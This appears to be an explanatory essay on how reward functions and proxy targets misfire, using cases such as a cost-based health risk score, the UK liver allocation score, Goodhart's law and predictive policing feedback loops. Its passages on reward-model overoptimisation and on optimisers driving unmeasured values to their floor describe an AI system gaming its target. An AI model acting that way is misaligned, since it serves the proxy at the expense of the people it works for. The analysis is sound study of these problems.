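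Vagueness is harder to rule out. "Tastier" may lack a sharp boundary, as "bald" does. If so, it is indeterminate whether the pie is tastier, and premises 1 and 3 are not definitely true. A range of numbers can reproduce Chang's pattern. If the sorbet scores 10, the pie scores anything from 8 to 12, and cream adds 1, then pie with cream always beats plain pie, but neither version beats the sorbet at every point in the range. A designer could use such a range to find the choices where every reasonable score gives the same ranking, and leave the rest to a person.

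A more practical reply is that a system must act anyway, so its designer may as well score its options with a single number. This has some force, because a system that swaps freely between options on a par might exchange pie with cream for sorbet, and then sorbet for plain pie, ending up with something worse than it started with. A single score prevents this, though so would a record of past swaps. But having to choose doesn't make the chosen option better, so we can't infer that pie is at least as good as sorbet just because a machine serves it.

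Sometimes a system can also defer. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a parrot loose in an automated factory whose software has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The software could ask a person what to do or shut down safely. But if the parrot flies straight at the production line, the software has to act at once, and people can review the decision afterwards.

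### Weighted sums

Designers who want a system to respect several values can add them up with weights, which act as exchange rates. But some reasonable compromises are out of reach of any weighted sum. Take the three bus networks described earlier: A earns £3 million and reaches 60 per cent of low-income households, B £1 million and 75 per cent, and C nothing and 90 per cent. Let each percentage point be worth λ million pounds. Then:

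- B beats A only if 1 + 75λ > 3 + 60λ, so λ must be above 0.133
- B beats C only if 1 + 75λ > 90λ, so λ must be below 0.067

No value of λ meets both conditions, so a weighted sum never selects B. Yet a city might reasonably want B, which reaches more households than A and earns more than C. Vamplew and colleagues describe such options as lying in concave regions of the Pareto front, the set of options where doing better in one respect means doing worse in another. A different formula, such as one with a large penalty for coverage below 75 per cent, would select B and still produce a single number. The bus example therefore counts only against fixed weights, not against other ways of scoring a one-off choice.

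Strict priorities are also hard to put into one number. Some people think that safety always comes first and that comfort matters only between equally safe options. If both vary continuously, no finite weight on safety expresses this view, because a big enough gain in comfort would outweigh a small enough loss of safety. The view also violates the continuity axiom. Anyone who held it consistently would give up every comfort to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk, so most people who say "safety first" probably mean that safety should have a very high weight or meet a minimum standard.

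### Constraints and their prices

A constraint seems to avoid exchange rates altogether, but it often implies one. Consider a factory that emits x tonnes of a pollutant a day and earns a daily profit, in thousands of pounds, of

20x − x²

With no limit, the factory emits 10 tonnes and earns £100,000. Under a cap of 6 tonnes, it emits 6 and earns £84,000. At that point, profit rises with emissions at a rate of 20 − 2 × 6 = 8, or £8,000 a tonne. Replacing the cap with a charge of £8,000 a tonne would lead to the same decision, because the factory would then maximise 12x − x², which is highest at x = 6. Economists call this £8,000 the constraint's shadow price. A cap of 9 tonnes has a shadow price of £2,000, and a cap of 12 tonnes has a shadow price of zero because the factory would emit only 10 tonnes anyway.

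The cap and the charge produce the same emissions only while conditions stay the same. If demand rises and the profit becomes 26x − x², a factory under the cap still emits 6 tonnes, and the shadow price rises to £14,000. A factory that pays £8,000 a tonne emits 9 tonnes. A regulator who set the cap to protect people's health never had to believe that a tonne of pollution was worth £8,000, and would have no reason to think it was worth £14,000 once demand rose. The shadow price measures what the limit costs the factory, which may be very different from the harm the limit prevents.

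When the options are discrete, there may be no price that produces the same choice as a rule. If a rule requires at least 70 per cent of low-income households to be near a stop, a profit-maximiser will choose network B, but no price would lead it to make that choice.

Replacing a constraint with a fixed payment also fails when the best policy has to randomise. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) shows this with a very small problem, which we can restate as an app that earns 1p for each advert it shows and nothing for a health notice. A rule requires the app to show notices at least half the time on average, and the app keeps no record of what it showed before. Its best policy is to choose each item by tossing a fair coin. If we replace the rule with a payment for each notice, the app should show only adverts when the payment is below 1p and only notices when it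 is above 1p. At exactly 1p every policy earns the same, so the payment doesn't favour tossing the coin. Szepesvári's remedy is to keep adjusting the payment during training, raising it when the system breaks the constraint and lowering it otherwise.

Limits on averages can also break the independence axiom. If emissions may average at most 6 tonnes, a plan that earns £1 million and emits 6 tonnes is better than one that earns £2 million but emits 7, which the limit forbids. But when each plan is paired with a third that earns nothing and emits 5 tonnes, and a coin toss picks one of the pair, both gambles meet the limit on average. The gamble that includes the forbidden plan has the higher expected profit, so the preference reverses.

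In *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, Kloumann and Tygert (2020) favour setting limits over optimising a metric because they think limits can be more robust when people disagree or some try to cheat, unless too many people push against the limits.

### Keeping the goals separate

Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives a system a list of rewards instead of one. A self-driving car might receive separate scores for travel time, energy use and expected harm. Vamplew and colleagues recommend that the system first learn a set of policies, each best under a different trade-off. Someone then selects a policy, the system carries it out, and an overseer reviews the result. If the overseer wants a different trade-off, the system can switch policies without learning from scratch, and the separate scores help explain what it gave up.

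A list of rewards can also express more than a single reward can. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that, for any set of deterministic policies, some list of Markov rewards characterises it. The broadcaster, for example, could count each party's appearances separately and require at least one a day from each, without enlarging the state.

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) propose the approach in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* for cases where stakeholders' values conflict. Somebody still has to pick a policy, so the conflict remains, and with many goals there may be too many policies for anyone to inspect. Some versions also base each decision on the rewards collected so far, so the system must keep receiving rewards after deployment (*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, 2026).

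### What follows for moral values?

The axioms concern only the form of a person's preferences, not whether those preferences are good. A landlord who wants to evict as many tenants as possible can satisfy all five, and a kind person with inconsistent preferences may break several. Proving that a reward function exists for a goal is therefore no evidence that the goal is worth pursuing. The axioms also do not settle whose preferences to use or how to combine the welfare of different people.

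Psychologists have found that people often violate the axioms, but this doesn't refute the reward hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues distinguish people's goals from how they pursue them, and someone who notices a cycle in their own preferences may well regard it as a mistake. There would be stronger evidence against the hypothesis if people still rejected an axiom after careful thought, as those who believe in absolute limits may reject continuity.

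The broadcaster's problem is weak evidence that moral values resist measurement, because adding one fact to the state solves it. Parity is a more serious problem, since even a complete record of the past would not show whether the pie is better than the sorbet. It is still an open question whether parity exists, because vagueness could explain the same cases. But on either account, a single score is more precise than the values behind it, so when two options are close, the system's choice may depend on a number the designer could reasonably have set differently.

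Even where a suitable number exists, designers may not be able to find it. Interconnects' *Reward is not enough* accepts that an exact function for human intentions probably exists, but argues that it is so sensitive to small changes that searching for it would do more harm than good. This is a conjecture, but the theorems give no reason to dismiss it, because Bowling and colleagues' method for constructing a reward function starts from preferences that already satisfy all five axioms, and a designer rarely has those.

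## What goes wrong when the target stands in for what matters?

Most designers start from a proxy that somebody already records, such as arrests, exam results or medical bills. The proxy may reflect what matters more accurately for some people than for others, and it may become less useful once a system acts on it.

### Construct validity

Social scientists have long worked with proxies because they study things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence and social class. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) recommends their methods to people who build algorithms. These methods test a measure's reliability (whether similar inputs give similar results) and its construct validity (whether the results capture what the measure is meant to capture). *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper about using language models as judges, links unreliability with random errors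 and invalidity with systematic ones. Taking more measurements averages out random errors but not systematic ones.

Many American school districts score teachers by the change in their pupils' test results. Jacobs and Wallach describe Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching rarely changes that much in a year, so the score probably reflected something other than his teaching.

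A similar check would have caught a fault in Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. Its software added up each claimant's wages over monthly periods set by the date of their claim. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could seem to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefit as a result. Every payment in the records was correct, but moving the start date by a few days would have changed the total.

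Validity takes more work to check. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, each of which amounts to a question about the measure.

| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | If income measures social and economic status, a chief executive ranks above a barista, as we would expect. |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Income alone ranks an artist with large savings too low. |
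| Convergent | Does it agree with other good measures? | Sarah Wysocki, a teacher, got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. |
| Discriminant | Does it also pick up something else? | A measure of status that matched gender perfectly would be partly a measure of gender. |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that played no part in building it? | A measure of height should help to predict weight. |
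| Hypothesis | Do the results fit what we already know about the construct? | People of lower status tend to have worse health, so a measure of status should reproduce that pattern. |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Universal Credit claimants went without money they needed. |

The usual test in machine learning, which checks a model's predictions against the same label for people who weren't in its training data, answers none of these questions. COMPAS, the tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. A model can predict arrests very well even though some arrests are mistaken and many crimes never lead to one. Comparing COMPAS with other risk scores won't reveal the problem if they also predict arrests. Jacobs and Wallach add that validity is a matter of degree, so no single check can establish that a measure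 is valid.

### Medical costs as a proxy for illness

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from trained staff and help coordinating their care. Many of these systems use a commercial risk score to choose the patients. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used score with records from a large hospital. They could see the model's inputs and the label it learned to predict, as well as the scores, which is unusual for a commercial product. The inputs described a patient's use of care in one year, such as cardiologist visits and X-rays. The label was the patient's total medical costs in the next year.

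The score looked fair when judged by that label, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have very similar costs. But the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more chronic illnesses and less well controlled diabetes and blood pressure.

Both findings can be true because the health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to unequal access to care. In an invented example, each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for a white patient and $1,600 for a Black patient, and a hospital enrols everyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000. A white patient then needs four conditions to qualify, and a Black patient needs five. This gap would remain even if every cost prediction were perfect, because the spending itself is unequal.

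Comparing average costs would not have exposed the problem either. According to an earlier summary of the work, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), Black patients cost more on average because they had more illness, but lower spending on each illness offset much of the difference.

Two of Jacobs and Wallach's questions would have done better. The discriminant question is whether the score reflects something other than need. Only about 18 per cent of the patients the score selected for the programme were Black, surprisingly few given how much worse Black Americans' health is on average. The predictive question is whether patients with equal scores are equally healthy, and they were not.

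Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Their simulation changes who gets a place, so it measures how far the score misallocated places relative to how ill patients were. It does not measure how much healthier the newly enrolled patients would become, which depends on the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme.

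The researchers also trained new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the top 3 per cent of scores when the label was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. A third label, avoidable costs such as those of emergency visits, gave a figure in between. The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent. These tests on past records are good evidence that the label caused most of the bias, but they do not show which label any hospital uses today.

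The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It counts mild asthma and heart failure equally, and it depends on diagnoses, which people with poor access to care are less likely to get. So a model trained on it may still understate how ill some Black patients are.

Cost could be seen as the insurers' actual target rather than a proxy, since they do care about costs. This is partly consistent with the earlier summary, which describes cost as the right quantity from the companies' point of view and attributes the problem to the gap between their aims and society's. The score may be perfectly valid for an insurer forecasting next year's bills, but it stopped being valid when hospitals treated it as a measure of who needed help. Even a hospital that cared only about money would have reason to prefer another label, because a programme can save only the costs that better care would avoid, and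 much of what an ill patient costs is unavoidable.

### The British liver score

A proxy can also measure the right kind of thing over too short a period. The United Kingdom has fewer donor livers than patients who need them. Until 2018, livers from deceased donors went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its patients by need. In March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation, began offering livers nationally to named patients. The national scheme covers livers from donors who died after a brain injury, about half of the total. Local centres still decide who gets livers from donors whose hearts had stopped.

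The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes three goals that the designers considered:

- Need would put the sickest patients first, so that fewer die while waiting, though some of them may not live long after the operation.
- Utility would put first the patients who will live longest with a new liver. These tend to be less ill, so more of the sickest would die waiting.
- Benefit would put first the patients who gain the most extra life from the transplant.

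Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe how the designers chose the basis for offering livers. The designers modelled survival on the waiting list and survival after a transplant separately, then simulated who would have received livers under each model and under a combination of the two, which measures benefit. They compared deaths on the list and total years of life, and the combination performed best.

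The scheme's Transplant Benefit Score uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient. It works over a period of five years, or 1,826 days. Adding up a patient's chances of being alive on each of those days gives the number of days the patient can expect to live within the period. The score is

expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

where neither figure can exceed 1,826. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. If the offer falls through, the next patient on the list gets one.

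Researchers tested how this affects people of different ages by combining records from the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh with synthetic data. The unit assessed 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease between 2002 and 2023, of whom 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to join the waiting list. The table gives the medians for two age groups. UKELD measures the severity of liver disease using blood tests.

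| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 263 days | 861 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

Because these are medians, the last row is not exactly the difference between the two above it. The older group's advantage comes mainly from predicted survival without a transplant, which differs by 598 days between the two groups. Predicted survival with a transplant differs by only 26 days, because most people in both groups live nearly to the end of the five years, after which survival no longer counts towards the score. The score was meant to balance need against later survival, but it therefore depends almost entirely on the model's estimate of need.

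An invented example shows how much the length of the period matters. Margaret is 65 and will live 1 year without a transplant and 12 with one. Tom is 30 and will live 3 years without a transplant and 30 with one.

| Years the score counts | Margaret's benefit | Tom's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| 14 | 12 − 1 = 11 | 14 − 3 = 11 |
| 20 | 12 − 1 = 11 | 20 − 3 = 17 |

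Margaret comes first over five years, and Tom comes first over 20. Doubling the five-year period to ten would not change the order, because Margaret would still be alive for all of it.

Real patients differ less than Margaret and Tom. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares people who had transplants with people who did not, over a period long enough for some groups to average more than 12 years of life. Transplant patients aged 18 to 29 gained 4.93 years, those aged 30 to 49 gained 6.43, those aged 50 to 69 gained 6.30, and those aged 70 or older gained 3.67. On these figures, a longer horizon would make the middle two groups about equal and would not put the youngest adults first. But the comparison also has a cut-off, so it misses later gains. The transplant patients may also have differed from the others in ways that affected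 how long they lived.

### Warnings, cancer and the scheme's results

A patient group objected to the five-year limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began. "Capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients," it wrote. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues trace the limit to convenience, because the designers had only five years of follow-up data. The 2022 revision of the score kept the limit.

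Narayanan and colleagues also describe a 2023 *Financial Times* investigation into the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. Meredith learned by accident that the score existed, then found that doctors could not override it and patients could not appeal. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The Edinburgh figures suggest a slightly weaker claim. Many younger patients needed a severity above 60, which counts as highly urgent, before a liver offer became likely. Some older patients were likely to get an offer with a severity below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list. The severity scores used in the United States and in Eurotransplant, a group of European countries that share organs, did not rank patients by age.

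The waiting-list model predicted that a patient with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. This lowered cancer patients' scores, and for about the first three years they rarely got livers through the scheme. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the designers fitted separate models to cancer patients and to everyone else. The two groups may have differed in age or general health, which could explain the prediction. The scheme's monitoring committee noticed how few offers cancer patients were getting, and NHS Blood and Transplant's liver advisers agreed in November 2019 to set up a working group. New estimates took effect in October 2022.

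A reader's comment beneath the article defends the scheme by citing a reply in *The Lancet*, in which doctors argue that young people with cancer often have more stable livers and may do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That could justify a lower priority for some of them, but it gives no reason to think that cancer prolongs life. Better estimates can correct a wrong prediction about cancer patients. The age problem is harder to correct, because even a perfect five-year prediction would ignore anything that happens after five years.

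The scheme's defenders rely mainly on its results. Allen and colleagues report that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years, while survival after transplants did not get worse. Patients also lived longer from the date they joined the list. This is real evidence that the change saved lives, but it compares the periods before and after 2018, when the score and the national list were introduced together. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that much of the improvement came from national sharing, which helped very ill patients in regions with few livers, or from a better measure of need.

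The later figures are less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports the proportion of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. It was 10 to 11 per cent in the years before the scheme and has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent since. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, so the score may not have caused the higher figures.

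Fewer deaths on the waiting list would not settle the complaint about age. A score that mostly measures need should reduce those deaths, and a count of deaths treats a 30-year-old's the same as a 70-year-old's. To test the complaint, NHS Blood and Transplant would have to compare the years of life that different allocations would save, including years beyond the fifth year.

### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the scheme in 2025. In April, seven patient organisations submitted a joint response, published as PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors typically diagnose in a person's twenties or thirties. The organisations objected to the five-year limit and to the omission of quality of life from the score. One patient described waiting more than three years and becoming too ill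 in the second year to do anything but nap on the sofa. The score gives no weight to this because it counts every day alive equally, whatever the patient is able to do.

PSC Support's *NLOS: Our Response to the Review* describes the draft recommendations that followed in September. The reviewers proposed a score based on need that would include quality of life and more clinical facts than UKELD does, although nobody yet has a validated way to measure quality of life for this purpose. They also recommended not using age as an unadjusted variable, giving extra points for some diagnoses, and allowing patients to appeal. The draft acknowledged that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect.

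In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin*, on behalf of NHS Blood and Transplant, that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe was one of the researchers behind the Edinburgh analysis of age. The existing scheme remained in the allocation policy that took effect that October.

The reviewers thus proposed replacing benefit with need, though they could have kept benefit and counted more years. How Margaret and Tom would fare depends on how need is defined. If it means the time a patient has left without a transplant, Margaret still comes first, with one year against Tom's three. If it means the severity of liver disease alone, and their blood tests match, they tie. The recommendation about age may therefore matter more to younger patients than the change of goal. A score based on need also leaves out the decades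 Tom could gain, which some people will think is right and others will consider a waste of a scarce organ.

### Goodhart's law

The more strictly a system follows a target, the less it can account for things the target omits. PSC Support describes the local allocation of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped as a lifeline for some patients, because it lets doctors help people whom the national score puts at a disadvantage.

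In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. People usually shorten Goodhart's law to the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) sets out four mechanisms by which this happens, drawn from work by Manheim and Garrabrant.

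Regressional Goodhart arises because a proxy is never a perfect guide. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone will get some good players, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best. Suppose a proxy M equals the true value G plus an independent error, that both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and that we measure each from its average. Then the best estimate of G for someone with a proxy score of m is

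m × (variance of G) / (variance of G + variance of the error)

If the two variances are equal, a candidate who scores 20 points above average on the proxy is probably only about 10 points above average in true value. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest mechanism to deal with, because a designer who knows the variances can correct for it. The correction doesn't change who comes first, provided the errors follow the same pattern for everyone. In the hospital case they didn't, because costs understated illness more for Black patients than for white patients.

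Extremal Goodhart occurs when a system selects such extreme values of a proxy that the proxy no longer reflects what matters. Suppose that patients who cost more are usually sicker, but that the few who cost over $1 million a year are mostly stable people on one very expensive drug. A programme that enrols the costliest 10 per cent of patients will include mostly very ill people, but if it enrols only the costliest 0.1 per cent, most of them may be stable patients who take the drug.

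In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but neither causes the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model, which learns to predict how highly people will rate a chatbot's answers. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Training a chatbot to maximise that score will then produce longer answers that are no more informative.

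The fourth mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, involves people or systems that deliberately manipulate the proxy, as when someone games a credit score.

The harm optimisation does depends partly on how large the errors can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse the same equation, in which the proxy equals the goal plus an error. When the errors are normally distributed, Goodhart's law is very weak, and a higher score remains a good sign. But some errors follow a power law, which makes huge values rare but not vanishingly rare. If large errors are more common than equally large differences in the goal, a higher score among the very top scores goes with a worse outcome.

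In an invented example of the danger, a charity uses software to find the most valuable project among its grant applications. The projects' true values are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The software scores each project at its true value, except that one application in 1,000 contains a typing error that adds a random amount of up to 1,000 points. The software picks the project with the highest score.

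| Applications searched | Average true value of the project it picks |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 |

Searching 100 applications gives a better result than searching 10, because there are more good projects to find and typing errors are still unlikely. With 10,000, the software almost certainly finds a typing error and picks a project no better than one drawn at random, even though the winning score keeps rising. A test on a few dozen applications would probably not have revealed this problem.

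These mechanisms only partly explain the medical cases. Costs understated Black patients' illness before any hospital ranked patients by cost, and the five-year limit would distort even a comparison between two people. In both cases the mismatch was there from the start, and patients missed out on places or livers because they were ranked by the score.

### When a target leaves something out

A target can measure everything it includes perfectly and still leave out something that matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved what follows in a simple model. A person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a machine a target that includes only some of them. The model assumes that:

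- The person's utility goes up whenever any attribute goes up, and the target goes up whenever any attribute it includes does.
- All the attributes draw on a shared resource, so raising any of them uses some of it and lowering any of them frees some.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The target never changes, and the machine goes on improving it until it approaches its highest possible value, or without end if it has none.

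Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the target ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and spend the freed resource on an attribute in the target. That would raise the target, so the state would not be final.

Their example of a recommendation system illustrates that this need not be a disaster. The designer cares about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The target includes only revenue and engagement quality, because the other two are harder to measure. The figures below are invented and show one path that fits these rules, assuming no attribute can fall below zero.

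| | Revenue and engagement quality | Diversity and well-being | Target | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the target and utility rise together, because the system began with too little revenue and engagement quality. After the midpoint, further gains in the target lower utility, because the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh them. A designer who checked only the first half would conclude that the target worked well. The final state is only slightly worse than the start, because diversity and well-being could not fall below zero.

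Their second theorem concerns what happens when omitted attributes can fall much further. It also requires that, for any level of utility, the possible states that reach that level form a compact set, which here means that no attribute can rise or fall for ever while utility stays at that level. If and only if this condition holds, a low enough floor on an omitted attribute guarantees that optimisation will bring utility down to any level we name, or below it, whatever the target includes.

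In a simple example, a factory has two attributes, output a and safety b. Its owner cares about a + b but tells a machine to maximise a. Both attributes draw on a shared resource, which limits them to eᵃ + eᵇ ≤ 2, and both start at 0. Cutting safety to −1 lets output rise to 0.49, and cutting it to −5 lets output rise to 0.69. Output can't exceed about 0.693, but the machine keeps cutting safety for ever smaller gains. If safety can fall to −100, the owner ends up with a utility of about −99.3.

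If the limit is instead a + b ≤ 0, each unit of safety given up yields exactly one more unit of output. The machine can then raise output forever while the owner's utility stays at zero, which is why the extra condition rules this case out. Leaving safety out of the target is ruinous in the first factory because the last gains in output require giving up so much more safety than the first ones did.

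The theorem is correct, but few real systems meet all its assumptions. Most work within budgets and laws, and their operators stop them long before they reach a maximum. Many also start with some waste, so they can at first improve both the target and the attributes it omits. The liver scheme fits the assumption about resources well, since a liver that goes to one patient cannot go to another. But the years of life it ignores cannot fall below zero, and a patient who gains a lot in the first five years may also gain a lot afterwards. The model explains why such a scheme can neglect later years, but it gives no reason to expect unlimited harm.

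Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies: limiting how much the machine changes attributes that its target leaves out, and letting the person revise the target at intervals as conditions change. Under the second, the designer of the recommendation system could add diversity to the target at the midpoint, when utility is 20. But this works only if somebody is measuring diversity by then and the revision comes in time. NHS Blood and Transplant's committee was monitoring the number of livers offered to cancer patients, yet the correction took almost three years from the decision to set up a working group.

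## How do decisions distort the data used to judge them?

Monitoring can correct a bad target only if the data is accurate, and a system's own decisions can distort that data. A police force that sends more patrols to an area will record more crime there, even if the area has no more crime than anywhere else.

### Five kinds of feedback loop

Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on feedback loops in automated decisions and sorted the loops by the part of the process that a decision changes.

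| Loop | Example | What the decision changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A voice assistant often misunderstands non-native speakers, so they stop using it. | Who appears in the data |
| Individual | A news feed shifts a reader's opinion on a political issue. | The person the data describe |
| Feature | A video site records how long people watch, which depends on what it showed them. | The inputs to the model |
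| Outcome | A bank charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. | The label |
| Model | An employer finds out how well people do the job only if it hires them. | Which cases the model can learn from |

Sampling and model loops can leave a dataset that no longer represents the population. Feature and outcome loops can make the recorded figures a worse proxy for what they are meant to measure. An individual loop can do harm even when every record is accurate, because the decisions have changed the people.

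People can also drive a loop deliberately. If a college publishes its admission rule, some applicants will study harder and become better prepared, which is an individual loop. Others will only practise for the entrance test, which is a feature loop. The college will see higher scores from both groups.

### Recommenders trained on their own effects

Pagan and colleagues simulated each loop separately on an imaginary platform with 1,000 users in two groups. The system recommends a video to anyone whose predicted interest is above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it retrains as new clicks come in. In most runs, average interest is 0.7 in the first group and 0.3 in the second.

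In the sampling run, users who didn't get the recommendation left, and each newcomer was more likely to come from the group that was larger at the time. The second group shrank from 504 users to 89. In the individual run, recommendations changed people's interests, and the two groups moved towards opposite extremes. In the outcome run, a recommendation made a click more likely and the lack of one made it less likely. The retrained model then predicted clicks well, but it overestimated the first group's interest and underestimated the second group's, each by about 0.2.

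In the feature run, both groups were equally interested, but the starting data understated the second group's interest by 0.2. As the platform recorded how people responded to its recommendations, the new clicks corrected this bias. The researchers chose the rules for all these runs, so the results are evidence of what each loop can do, not of how often it happens on real platforms.

Clicks depend on both what people like and what a system shows them. Suppose half of all listeners like song X and half like song Y, but a music service recommends X 900 times and Y 100 times. It will record about 450 plays of X and 50 of Y. A model trained on the number of plays will rate X as nine times as popular and recommend it even more. A model trained on plays per recommendation will rate them equally. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) call this problem algorithmic confounding. They simulated recommenders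 that learn from behaviour the recommenders themselves caused, and found that this confounding increases homogeneity and decreases utility.

### Predictive policing as an urn

Predictive policing software forecasts where crimes will happen, so that a police force can send patrols there. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model a force with one officer and two areas, A and B, as an urn of coloured balls:

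1. The urn starts with a red ball for each past incident in A and a black ball for each one in B.
2. Each day the force draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area, and puts the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime, the force adds another ball of the same colour. If not, the urn stays as it was.

The share of red balls is therefore both the force's estimate of A's share of crime and A's chance of getting the next patrol. Ensign and colleagues want an area with 30 per cent of the crime to get 30 per cent of the patrols. They assume that the officer finds crime at its true rate in both areas, so the model leaves out officer prejudice.

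Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate, and the urn starts with six red balls and four black ones. The officer goes to A 60 per cent of the time, so about 60 per cent of new incidents come from A. The new records match the old ones, and nothing moves the split towards the correct 50 per cent. In the long run, the share of red balls settles at a random value between 0 and 1, drawn from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting numbers. With six red balls and four black, A has about a 75 per cent chance of ending up with more than half the patrols. With 60 red and 40 black, the final share will usually be between 50 and 70 per cent. A longer history makes the final share more predictable, but it also preserves any imbalance in that history.

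Now suppose an officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B. If B currently gets a share s of the patrols, its share of new records will be

0.11s / (0.11s + 0.10(1 − s))

B's share of new records is greater than its share of patrols, s, unless s is 0 or 1. When s is 0.5, B produces 52.4 per cent of new records, which is the share of patrols it ought to have. But once B has that share of patrols, it produces 54.8 per cent of new records, and its share of patrols keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that B ends up with all the patrols.

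The shift towards B can be very slow, however. If the areas start with equal records and follow their average course, A's record must grow about 58-fold before B's share reaches 60 per cent, and about 3.5 billion-fold before it reaches 90 per cent. The shift is faster when the rates differ more, or when the force discards old records, because recent patrols then account for more of the remaining records. Ensign and colleagues ran a simulation with estimated drug use in two areas of Oakland, California, and gave each ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day. Over 1,000 days, the patrols converged on the area with more drug use, which should have received only 56.7 per cent of them.

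Using incidents found as the target creates a feedback loop, because the force sends patrols where it expects to find incidents, and an incident enters the record only when a patrol finds it. Sending every patrol to B serves that target better than an even split, since 100 visits to B produce 11 finds on average, compared with 10.5 when the visits are split evenly. It is a mistake only if the force wants its patrols to match the distribution of crime.

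### Resident reports and a correction

Police also learn about crime from residents, who can report an incident whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues add these reports to the urn and weight each source. The table shows B's long-run share of patrols under their formula for two pairs of crime rates, assuming that residents in both areas report crime at its true rate.

| Weight on patrol finds | Rates of 10% in A and 11% in B | Rates of 10% in A and 30% in B |
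|---|---|---|
| 0% (reports only) | 52.4% | 75.0% |
| 50% | 53.6% | 82.3% |
| 90% | 62.4% | 95.3% |
| 100% (finds only) | 100% | 100% |

The top row shows the correct split. Even a modest flow of reports prevents a complete runaway, but the split stays wrong as long as what patrols find is counted at all. The error is also larger when the areas differ more, which is when a police force has the most to gain from a forecast.

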